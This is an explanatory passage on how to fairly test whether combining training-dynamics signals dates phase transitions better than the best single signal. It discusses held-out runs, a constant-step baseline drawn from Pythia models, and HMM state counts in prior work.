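A fair test needs complete runs that played no part in building the combination. Holding out individual checkpoints isn't enough, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical. The researcher should use one group of runs to choose the signals, lead corrections, scaling, penalty and number of states, then apply them unchanged to the other group. Van der Wal and colleagues standardise each statistic across seeds. Doing this before separating the two groups would let information from the test runs into the fit.

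The test also needs a reference for when the transitions happened, and that reference can't be one of the combined signals. The variant of modular addition in *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* would be suitable, because a researcher can move its transitions closer together or further apart. The researcher could then compare the combination's F1 and timing errors with those of the single signal that did best on the first group of runs. Choosing the best signal on the test runs would give that signal an unfair advantage.

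A combination of signals should also be compared with a baseline that always predicts the same training step. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia models, the HMM's first transition came at step 2,000 for every seed, so always predicting step 2,000 would reproduce that boundary perfectly in similar runs. A combination can improve on this baseline only where the timing of the boundary varies between runs.

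None of these studies shows that combining signals dates transitions more accurately than using the best single signal. Hu and colleagues come closest by comparing their HMM with one fitted only to the L2 norm. The single-metric HMM used 15 states instead of six for modular addition, and 13 instead of six for sparse parities. They prefer fewer states because each is easier to interpret, but they don't test which HMM places its boundaries closer to known transitions. They used their held-out runs to choose the number of states rather than to check the dates.
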